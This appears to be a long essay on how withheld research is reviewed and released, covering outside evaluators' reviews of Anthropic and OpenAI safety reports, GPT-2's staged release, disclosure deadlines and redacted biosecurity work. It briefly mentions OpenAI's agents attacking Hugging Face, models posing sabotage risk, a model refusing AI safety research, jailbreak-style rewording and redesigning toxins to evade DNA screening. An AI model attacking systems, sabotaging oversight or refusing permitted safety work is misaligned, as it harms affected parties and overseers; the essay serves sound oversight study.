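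However, the proof was only as reliable as the program. Less than three weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof for a circuit that supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations, and Google's own checking software accepted it. The company had exploited programming errors, which Google then fixed. Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move the need for trust from the scientists to the software and the cryptography. It found the errors only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions, and the part of the work that Google kept secret got no such scrutiny.

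The secret lasted about two months. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) described circuits that needed similar resources and explained how they worked. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated him. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that the key technique was already in a paper that Google's researchers had published four months before the proof. He also thinks the proof drew attention to the problem and showed that a solution existed, which can be the hardest part of finding one. Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to copy Google's approach, but Gidney now believes that it has negligible benefits and that researchers "should just publish openly."

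By September, entrants in an open competition had done better still. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports a circuit that needs 1,162 units of quantum memory and about 1.68 million of the most resource-intensive operations. Both numbers are below those Google had published for either of its circuits, although the counting methods differ somewhat. But Google had proved only upper limits, and *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) points out that beating those limits doesn't show that a circuit beats Google's actual figures, which remain secret. Google's circuits may be better than the limits suggest, but Google can't expect credit for an advantage it hasn't shown.

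An AI developer could in principle use the same technique to prove that a secret model had achieved a certain score on a public test. The computation required would be a serious obstacle, because the proof has to cover every step of the model's calculation, and a large model takes an enormous number of steps. A program also has to be able to check the statement being proved. It can count how many of 9,000 dangerous requests a model refused, but it can't check that the model would refuse all others.

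### Truth, originality and review

An ordinary commitment proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text is correct. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. Over two years he presented 14 notes about them to the academy, and for four of these he had first deposited a sealed note with a very similar title. Other scientists also deposited notes on N-rays. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus should have needed to work. Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. N-rays didn't exist, and nobody ever asked the academy to open the sealed notes because nobody wanted credit for the discovery any more.

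The text may also contain somebody else's idea. On 20 July 1869 Louis Pasteur read a new Austrian publication about a silkworm disease that he was also studying. Six days later he deposited a sealed note disputing its conclusions point by point, "to avoid any debate over priority". The date on that note is genuine, but Pasteur was responding to work that was already public. The security company VulnCheck noticed a similar difficulty in Anthropic's ledger. For several of the flaws, a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, so someone else may have found it first.

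A hash also doesn't show that anyone has checked the work. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% of them as real flaws. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, but it had sent 3,225 of these directly, without this independent check, and it warns that they may include false alarms. The severity ratings in the ledger, rather than the hashes, show whether a firm has assessed a finding.

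## Having withheld safety work reviewed by outsiders

A laboratory that won't publish its safety work can still have it checked by a few outsiders, who keep its secrets and tell the public what they think of the evidence. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

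Readers of such a review can't see the evidence themselves, so they have to trust the outsiders who have seen it. They have better grounds for that trust if they know what the outsiders saw, who funds those outsiders and whether the developer could change the review.

### Reviews and independent assessments

Outsiders can check secret work in two ways. In a review, the developer writes an argument, for example that its model is safe to use, and the outsiders look for weak steps and missing evidence. In an independent assessment, the outsiders choose the question, ask for the data they need and work out their own answer.

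A laboratory might report that filtering its training data halved deception, but refuse to say which documents it removed. A reviewer would read the list and the test results, and judge whether they support the claim. An independent assessor might test whether the model deceives people in situations the laboratory didn't cover.

A review takes less time and catches bad reasoning well. It is less likely to catch a danger the developer overlooked or chose not to mention, because the reviewer starts from the developer's list.

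### What to agree on before the work starts

The outsiders and the developer should first agree on which files and systems the outsiders may use, whom they may interview, and when they will get everything. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, had trouble with access when they investigated the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

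Developers also need to know that the outsiders will keep their secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR also tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on AI developers, except in official communications. This protects the developers, but a METR researcher who knows from inside information that a company's public claim is misleading may have to stay silent until METR publishes something.

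The two sides should also agree, before anyone sees results, on who picks the questions and tests and what would count as a failure. Otherwise a developer that dislikes the first results can argue for easier tests.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and METR says it also uses them for its own research and engineering. It promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

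Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission for access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator has a reason to soften a harsh report if it might end that access.

Finally, the agreement should state what the developer may remove and whether the outsiders need its permission to publish. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a safety argument has a serious flaw, and that outsiders would find 70% of such flaws. If they can publish whatever they find, a favourable report lowers the chance of a flaw to

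(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%.

Now suppose the developer can quietly delete an unwelcome finding, and would do so half the time. A flawed argument then gets a favourable report 65% of the time, either because the outsiders missed the flaw (30%) or because the developer deleted the finding (35%). A favourable report now leaves a 14% chance that the argument is flawed, although the outsiders did the same work. If the outsiders are free to reveal that the developer removed something important, readers won't mistake the edited report for a favourable one.

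### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's description of its early work with AI companies as informal pilots, without the formal arrangements and guaranteed access that METR thought outside evaluators needed.

METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report was much more systematic. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little "sabotage risk", the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR: the full report and the redacted version, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an internal ruling on Opus 4's abilities.

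METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up on some of the answers in writing and in interviews. For example, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

Both organisations revised their documents during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, and the published version listed nine and three. Anthropic had dealt with some of the original problems, and METR had added new ones. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The revisions improved the report, but readers of a finished review can easily overestimate how strong the developer's first argument was. METR avoided this by giving the earlier numbers.

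Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, and METR judged them by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- **Balance:** did Anthropic strike a reasonable balance between its legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** do the redactions affect any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

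METR found the redactions fairly small and reasonable. The redacted text covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ from each other, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was complete.

One group of redactions did matter to METR's verdict. METR judged Opus 4's capabilities partly from secret information about how the model compared with an earlier one, and it recommended that Anthropic summarise this information for the public. Anthropic then said in its public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better algorithms. It still withheld the estimate itself, but readers could now see that METR's conclusion depended on it.

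In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR, 2026).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the five passages that Anthropic removed from the later version. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR noted that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security to the label. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic and would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside.

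Those five passages were only part of the secret evidence. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately. METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public report, but it tried to show where the answers had changed its opinion. For instance, it had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause, and METR replaced its objection with the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence".

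Elsewhere METR stated that it had downgraded a problem from significant to minor. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for harmful incentives, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. METR learned this privately, along with the results of a basic human check of those environments, which largely reassured it.

Anthropic privately told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

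These labels help readers see which conclusions public evidence supports and which depend on METR's word. Readers still can't judge whether METR was right to accept Anthropic's explanation of the refusals, because they don't know what the explanation was.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of an unreleased model would lack this evidence and would have to rely more on the developer's own tests.

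METR's next review was less favourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) considered the results weak evidence because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

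METR had again used nonpublic material, including some that Anthropic had provided for an earlier review. METR criticized the argument, but the conclusion could still be sound, so the review does not show that the risk was high. It does provide some evidence that METR would publish criticism of a company it relied on for access.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. He said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

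On 18 September Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said the evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. The company acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

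Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's business includes helping companies and governments deploy AI. Readers of Faculty's reports should know both facts, though neither makes its findings wrong.

That month, evaluators issued an open letter setting out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. At the end of September, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord included independent evaluation among its four safety measures but didn't specify how it should be done.

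The companies' positions in private negotiations did not match their public promises. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, citing two people familiar with the talks. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. To prevent this, they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures could weaken the evaluations, because staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator confined to one company can't compare that company's safeguards with a competitor's.

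Reuters also saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often include such terms. But a detail about how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. A person who knew about past evaluations told Reuters that this overlap could lead to arguments and redactions.

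Anthropic replied that Reuters' description wasn't accurate for all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

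Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirmed part of their account, because the right to approve a report is a form of editorial control. Anthropic had a plausible reason to be more careful with people it didn't know, but its approach gives the least freedom to evaluators who might bring a fresh perspective.

On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Private interviews would address the problem of employees listening in.

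Anthropic announced three tiers of access the next day:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

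METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture.

Excluding legally privileged documents could leave out some of the most useful ones about a serious accident, because a company's lawyers often become involved after one. Without details of the architecture, METR may find that a model behaves dangerously but be less able to work out why, or whether the next model will have the same problem.

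Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. For example, METR could write that a missing figure was important to its conclusion and that it saw no good reason to withhold the figure. That would put public pressure on Anthropic, but the figure would stay secret unless the company changed its mind.

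SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. An evaluator in that position may worry that harsh criticism will count against it, even if Anthropic never intends this.

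### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI had tried its own arrangement that summer. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak with some of its technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

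By agreement, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had no right to disclose those redactions independently. This was stricter than the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October. Readers can't tell from the summary alone whether OpenAI removed anything important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

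The outcome was clearer in 2025, after METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a public comment that the redactions covered some details of an assurance checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of these affected METR's conclusions. Such a list takes only a few lines and gives readers far more information than a general statement that the developer removed confidential material.

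The report on the Hugging Face attack shows that a developer can influence a text through comments as well as redactions. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. According to both groups, the report lost nothing else that mattered to what they had concluded. They still defended its findings, and they spoke well of the access they eventually got.

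But METR and Redwood also admitted that their drafting, editing and redaction decisions were affected by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Their concern was reasonable, because a company that expects a humiliating report may not let anyone investigate next time. Still, a change in emphasis can leave readers less alarmed even when every fact remains, and readers can't see where it was made, as they can with a blacked-out passage. METR and Redwood could have reduced this problem by listing publicly the changes they made at OpenAI's suggestion.

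### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

METR published both a review and an independent assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, which makes it easier to see what each can reveal.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also seen a private version of the report and, according to KSL, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

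From 12 August to 29 October, METR assessed whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic provided data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

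METR also decided for itself how much weight to give each piece of evidence. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's work can speed up without the whole company improving at the same rate.

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times from Anthropic's own index of test scores. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so nobody could have calculated it from public data. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is much less certain than METR's broader finding that progress had accelerated.

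Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

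Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the missing evidence. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times and it had no confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Other experts, who might interpret the evidence differently, therefore cannot examine it.

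Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks.

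His safety argument is plausible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could help any competitor. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position shortly before a planned stock market listing, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic could keep the method secret and still make the findings easier to trust by giving a second group of evaluators the same evidence and letting them publish their own interpretation.

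McCandlish also wrote that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before they arrived. It is therefore a poor guide to how often Anthropic will redact METR's reports under the terms it announced in October.

### Outside review of research papers

AI safety papers rarely cite such outside checks, judging by the small pilot study in which Navaie found none in ten papers. Four of the papers were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, three about adversarial testing and other safety evaluations, two about how models work internally, and one about robustness.

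The upper limit of 27.8% on the true share comes from the Wilson method. When a sample of n papers contains no examples, the limit is z² ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 papers, that is 3.84 ÷ 13.84. Navaie argues that outside verification therefore can't be common. That seems fair if "common" means half of all papers, but a quarter of them could still have it. He plans to code at least 30 papers with a second person. If they found no examples in 30, the upper limit would be 11.4%.

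The pilot also found that all four papers on adversarial testing and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, while none of the other six did. Such testing does not seem to have spread from researchers who specialise in breaking models to papers on how to train them.

Navaie proposes that anyone making a major safety claim should commission at least one hostile replication, in which an independent team tries to make the result fail. The researchers would publish such critiques alongside the paper and reward people who found flaws. They would also have to disclose any special access that an independent team wouldn't have.

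A paper with dangerous or commercially sensitive content can still get this kind of check. The laboratory with the secret training-data filter could arrange one at each of the four levels of Navaie's graded series, which he calls a disclosure ladder:

1. It publishes everything, including the list of removed documents, and anyone can try to repeat the experiment.
2. It redacts the list but publishes the rest, so other teams can check the tests and the statistics.
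3. It shows the list only to vetted outsiders, who can repeat the experiment and report whether it worked. METR's reviews of Anthropic use this level of access.
4. It postpones publication, in which case it can ask outsiders to test the method during the delay.

At every level except the first, the laboratory would have to give its reasons, state a condition for reconsidering, list the withheld items, and explain how it will reduce the resulting problems and how qualified people can get access. METR's four criteria cover the reasons for a redaction thoroughly, but none of them covers when the developer will review it. A detail about a model's training may be valuable today and of little use to rivals two years later.

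A less expensive option is to commission written reviews and publish them with the paper, much as METR's reviews accompany Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers can read the secret parts under a confidentiality agreement and put their names to their comments. Readers then learn of any doubts the reviewers have along with the result, before other developers start relying on it.

A laboratory that commissions a review picks the reviewers and may be tempted to drop the harshest one. It can guard against this by publishing the reviewers' names before they start and promising to release every review. If naming them early would reveal the subject of the project, it could publish a dated hash of the names instead. It should also fix any fee in advance. Reviewers who only read a paper can spot a bad argument or a missing test, but they may not notice that the data are wrong, so someone still needs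 to repeat the experiment behind a major safety claim.

### Questions to ask of a redacted review

No agreed standards or general legislation governed these reviews in October 2026, so readers have to check the terms of each one. These questions are a good start:

- **Did the outsiders choose the question?** If they only reviewed the developer's argument, they may have missed dangers that it left out.
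- **What did they ask for and not get?** A good review lists refusals and late deliveries as well as the documents its authors saw.
- **Who chose them, and what could they lose?** Future access can matter to an evaluator as much as money.
- **Could the developer block the report or edit it?** If so, a favourable report is weaker evidence, and a missing report may itself be a warning.
- **Could they disclose redactions?** If they couldn't, the absence of any visible gap tells the reader nothing.
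- **Which conclusions depend on the missing passages?** The developer may have removed a hundred harmless details, or the one figure that decides the matter.
- **Did private answers settle any objections?** The reviewers should mark each place where this happened.
- **What changed after the developer read the draft?** Changes in tone and emphasis count, as do problems that the developer fixed.
- **Has anyone else seen the same evidence?** Two groups that reach the same conclusion separately are harder to dismiss than one.
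- **When will the developer reconsider the redactions?** The review should give a date or a condition.

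## Releasing withheld work: stages, time limits and legal duties

After outsiders have reviewed its secret work, a laboratory still has to decide when to publish it. This decision is easy to put off, because people who don't know a paper exists won't complain that it is late, and its authors may have moved on to something else. Before delaying a paper, a laboratory should therefore decide how the delay will end.

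### Planning the end of a delay

The laboratory that can get chatbots to give dangerous instructions by rewording requests should promise to publish when the last company running the chatbots confirms its fix, or after 90 days if that comes first. The 90-day limit prevents a company that never fixes the problem from blocking publication, and the laboratory doesn't have to wait for the limit if every company finishes a month early.

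One named person should decide whether to extend the delay, because a paper can sit with a committee for a year without anyone refusing it. That person should have to write down the reason for any extension and set a new date, and preferably shouldn't run the business that benefits from the secrecy.

The plan also needs a rule for early release. If another team publishes the same trick, or criminals are already using it, withholding the work no longer protects anyone, and the laboratory's own evidence may help defenders. After a leak, the laboratory should publish its advice to defenders at once, but it can keep back anything that hasn't leaked, such as the code. It should prepare this advice at the start, because writing it after a leak could take weeks.

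In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) explains why delays tend to grow. A laboratory can always publish later but can't take a publication back, so waiting one more day looks like the careful choice each day. Crootof warns that a strong version of this precaution can paralyse useful research. A deadline helps because somebody has to argue for more secrecy when the deadline arrives.

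### GPT-2

OpenAI released its AI model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced it on 14 February, but the company at first released only a much smaller version, with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam.

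OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months, but it set no date for releasing the full model. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to a "staged release" of progressively larger versions.

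| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions; the two larger models, for selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far and a template for agreements with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model's weights and a program for detecting its text |

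(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million. The November date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).)

OpenAI wanted to learn from each version before releasing the next. If nobody misused the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI could be more confident about releasing the 774-million-parameter one. This evidence is limited, because a larger model may be good enough to help with a crime that a smaller one can't.

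*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's arrangements with research partners at four institutions. The partners studied bias, the detection of GPT-2's text, how readers responded to it, and how terrorists might use it. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send the company any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, though it decided what counted as a safety ground. This power was still narrower than the one Reuters later found in an evaluator's contract, which included a right to block publication of confidential information.

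Solaiman and colleagues note that each extra partner makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model in any month. The chance of a leak within six months is then 1 − 0.995^(4 × 6), or 11%, with four partners, and 45% with 20. A laboratory that shares secret work widely should expect to need its rule for early release.

### What OpenAI learned

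The partners found that GPT-2 could deceive people. OpenAI reported in August that, in research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might.

The Cornell team also had people rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small difference between the last two, 0.19 points, as one reason for releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

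OpenAI's program detected about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work in practice. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag only 990.

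OpenAI watched online forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. It acknowledged that it could easily miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. So the lack of evidence doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse, GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or OpenAI failed to see misuse that took place.

Other teams were catching up in the meantime, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model the same month, partly to show that it was possible.

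OpenAI released its own full model more than two months later. Larger language models had also appeared by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. That may have been useful as an experiment, but it is a poor safety reason for withholding a model. Under an early-release rule like the one described above, OpenAI would have reconsidered immediately after the Brown publication.

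Such a rule works only if a laboratory knows what others are doing. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI largely could not find out how far other replications had got, because researchers usually keep results private until they publish. They recommend better communication between laboratories, clearer ways of weighing a release, and legal and technical systems for sharing models with outside researchers. They also suggest vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms.

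### The critics

Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai reported the day after the announcement that academic language researchers were largely negative (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, 2019). They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Crootof adds that some people suggested the company rename itself "ClosedAI".

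The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* agreed with OpenAI, arguing that fake media was easier to generate than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. On this view, researchers have to consider how people will use a model before they release it.

The critics were probably right that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger. For the last two months of the delay, anyone could download a comparable model, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. But two months is a short test, and nobody could have known in February how it would turn out. Crootof took the charge of self-interest seriously, and she thinks a company should at least tell people what the system can do and why it is withholding it. OpenAI did both, so its critics had specific claims to respond to.

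### How staged release has changed

Few companies have completed a staged release as OpenAI did with GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard length for a staged release, and noted that substantial research on a system's social effects can take weeks, months or years. Stability AI tried a shorter staged release in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, its image-generation model. The company first let people use the model on company computers and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

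The larger change is that companies now often never release a model's weights, even at the last stage. In 2019 anyone could download the model released at each stage, and each was bigger than the one before. Now a company usually starts by giving a few chosen customers access, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon, and may then let everyone pay to use the same model on its servers.

This has a safety benefit, because the company can still add a filter or close a criminal's account after the release. But outsiders never get to run the model without permission and examine how it works. The company can also change or withdraw the model before anyone finishes testing it.

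The early stages of a release matter more when no open release follows, and the company chooses who takes part in them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. People who found something unflattering would then worry less about losing access, which evaluators still fear.

### What a time limit depends on

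In computer security, people who find a software flaw often give the software's maker 90 days to repair it before they publish the details, an arrangement called coordinated disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, publishes after 90 days if the flaw is still unrepaired. If the repair comes in time, the team generally waits another 30 days so that people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

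The 90 days allow time to write a repair, and the extra 30 allow time for it to spread. The threat of publication also gives the maker a reason to hurry. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline falls. Outsiders can then see that a delay is under way and when it should end. Anthropic's ledger lets them follow the company's reports in a similar way.

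The other common time limits have less to do with danger.

| Kind of delay | Length | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Usually 90 days | A private report to the maker | A repair or the deadline |
| Patent application | Normally 18 months | The first filing | Publication by the patent office |
| Google DeepMind's reported embargo on some papers | Six months | A decision inside the company | The end of the period, if managers approve the paper |
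| Embargo with no public end | Unknown | A decision inside the company | Another decision inside the company |

Patent law sets the same 18-month delay before publication for a kitchen tool and a method of training AI, because the delay doesn't depend on how dangerous the invention is. It does have the advantage that publication follows without a new decision by the inventor. With an open-ended embargo, someone in the company has to choose to publish, and they may never get round to it.

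AI laboratories can't simply copy the 90-day rule. Ninety days is probably long enough to add a filter to a chatbot, but if a training method fails, developers may have to retrain their models. In that case, a laboratory could tie the publication date to the next round of training. Waiting 90 days may achieve little for models that people have already downloaded.

The rule also works partly because one group finds the flaw and another repairs it, so Project Zero can publish without the maker's consent. When an AI company finds a dangerous tendency in its own unreleased model, it fills both roles, and no outsider can hold it to the deadline. The company could give an outside body a copy of the finding and permission to publish it on a fixed date.

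### Access for vetted applicants

Some details may stay dangerous past any reasonable deadline for release. A laboratory can then publish the finding without those details and let qualified people apply to see them.

Researchers at Microsoft and several other organisations did this in a 2025 paper in *Science*, "Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools" (Wittmann et al.). Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for the genes of a toxin or a virus, by looking for similarity to known dangerous sequences. The researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked different but their structure, and perhaps their function, stayed much the same. The screening software missed many of them.

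The team did this entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, it worked with the makers of the screening software on fixes that greatly improved detection. Some redesigned sequences still got through, so publishing all the sequences and code would have given an attacker a list to try.

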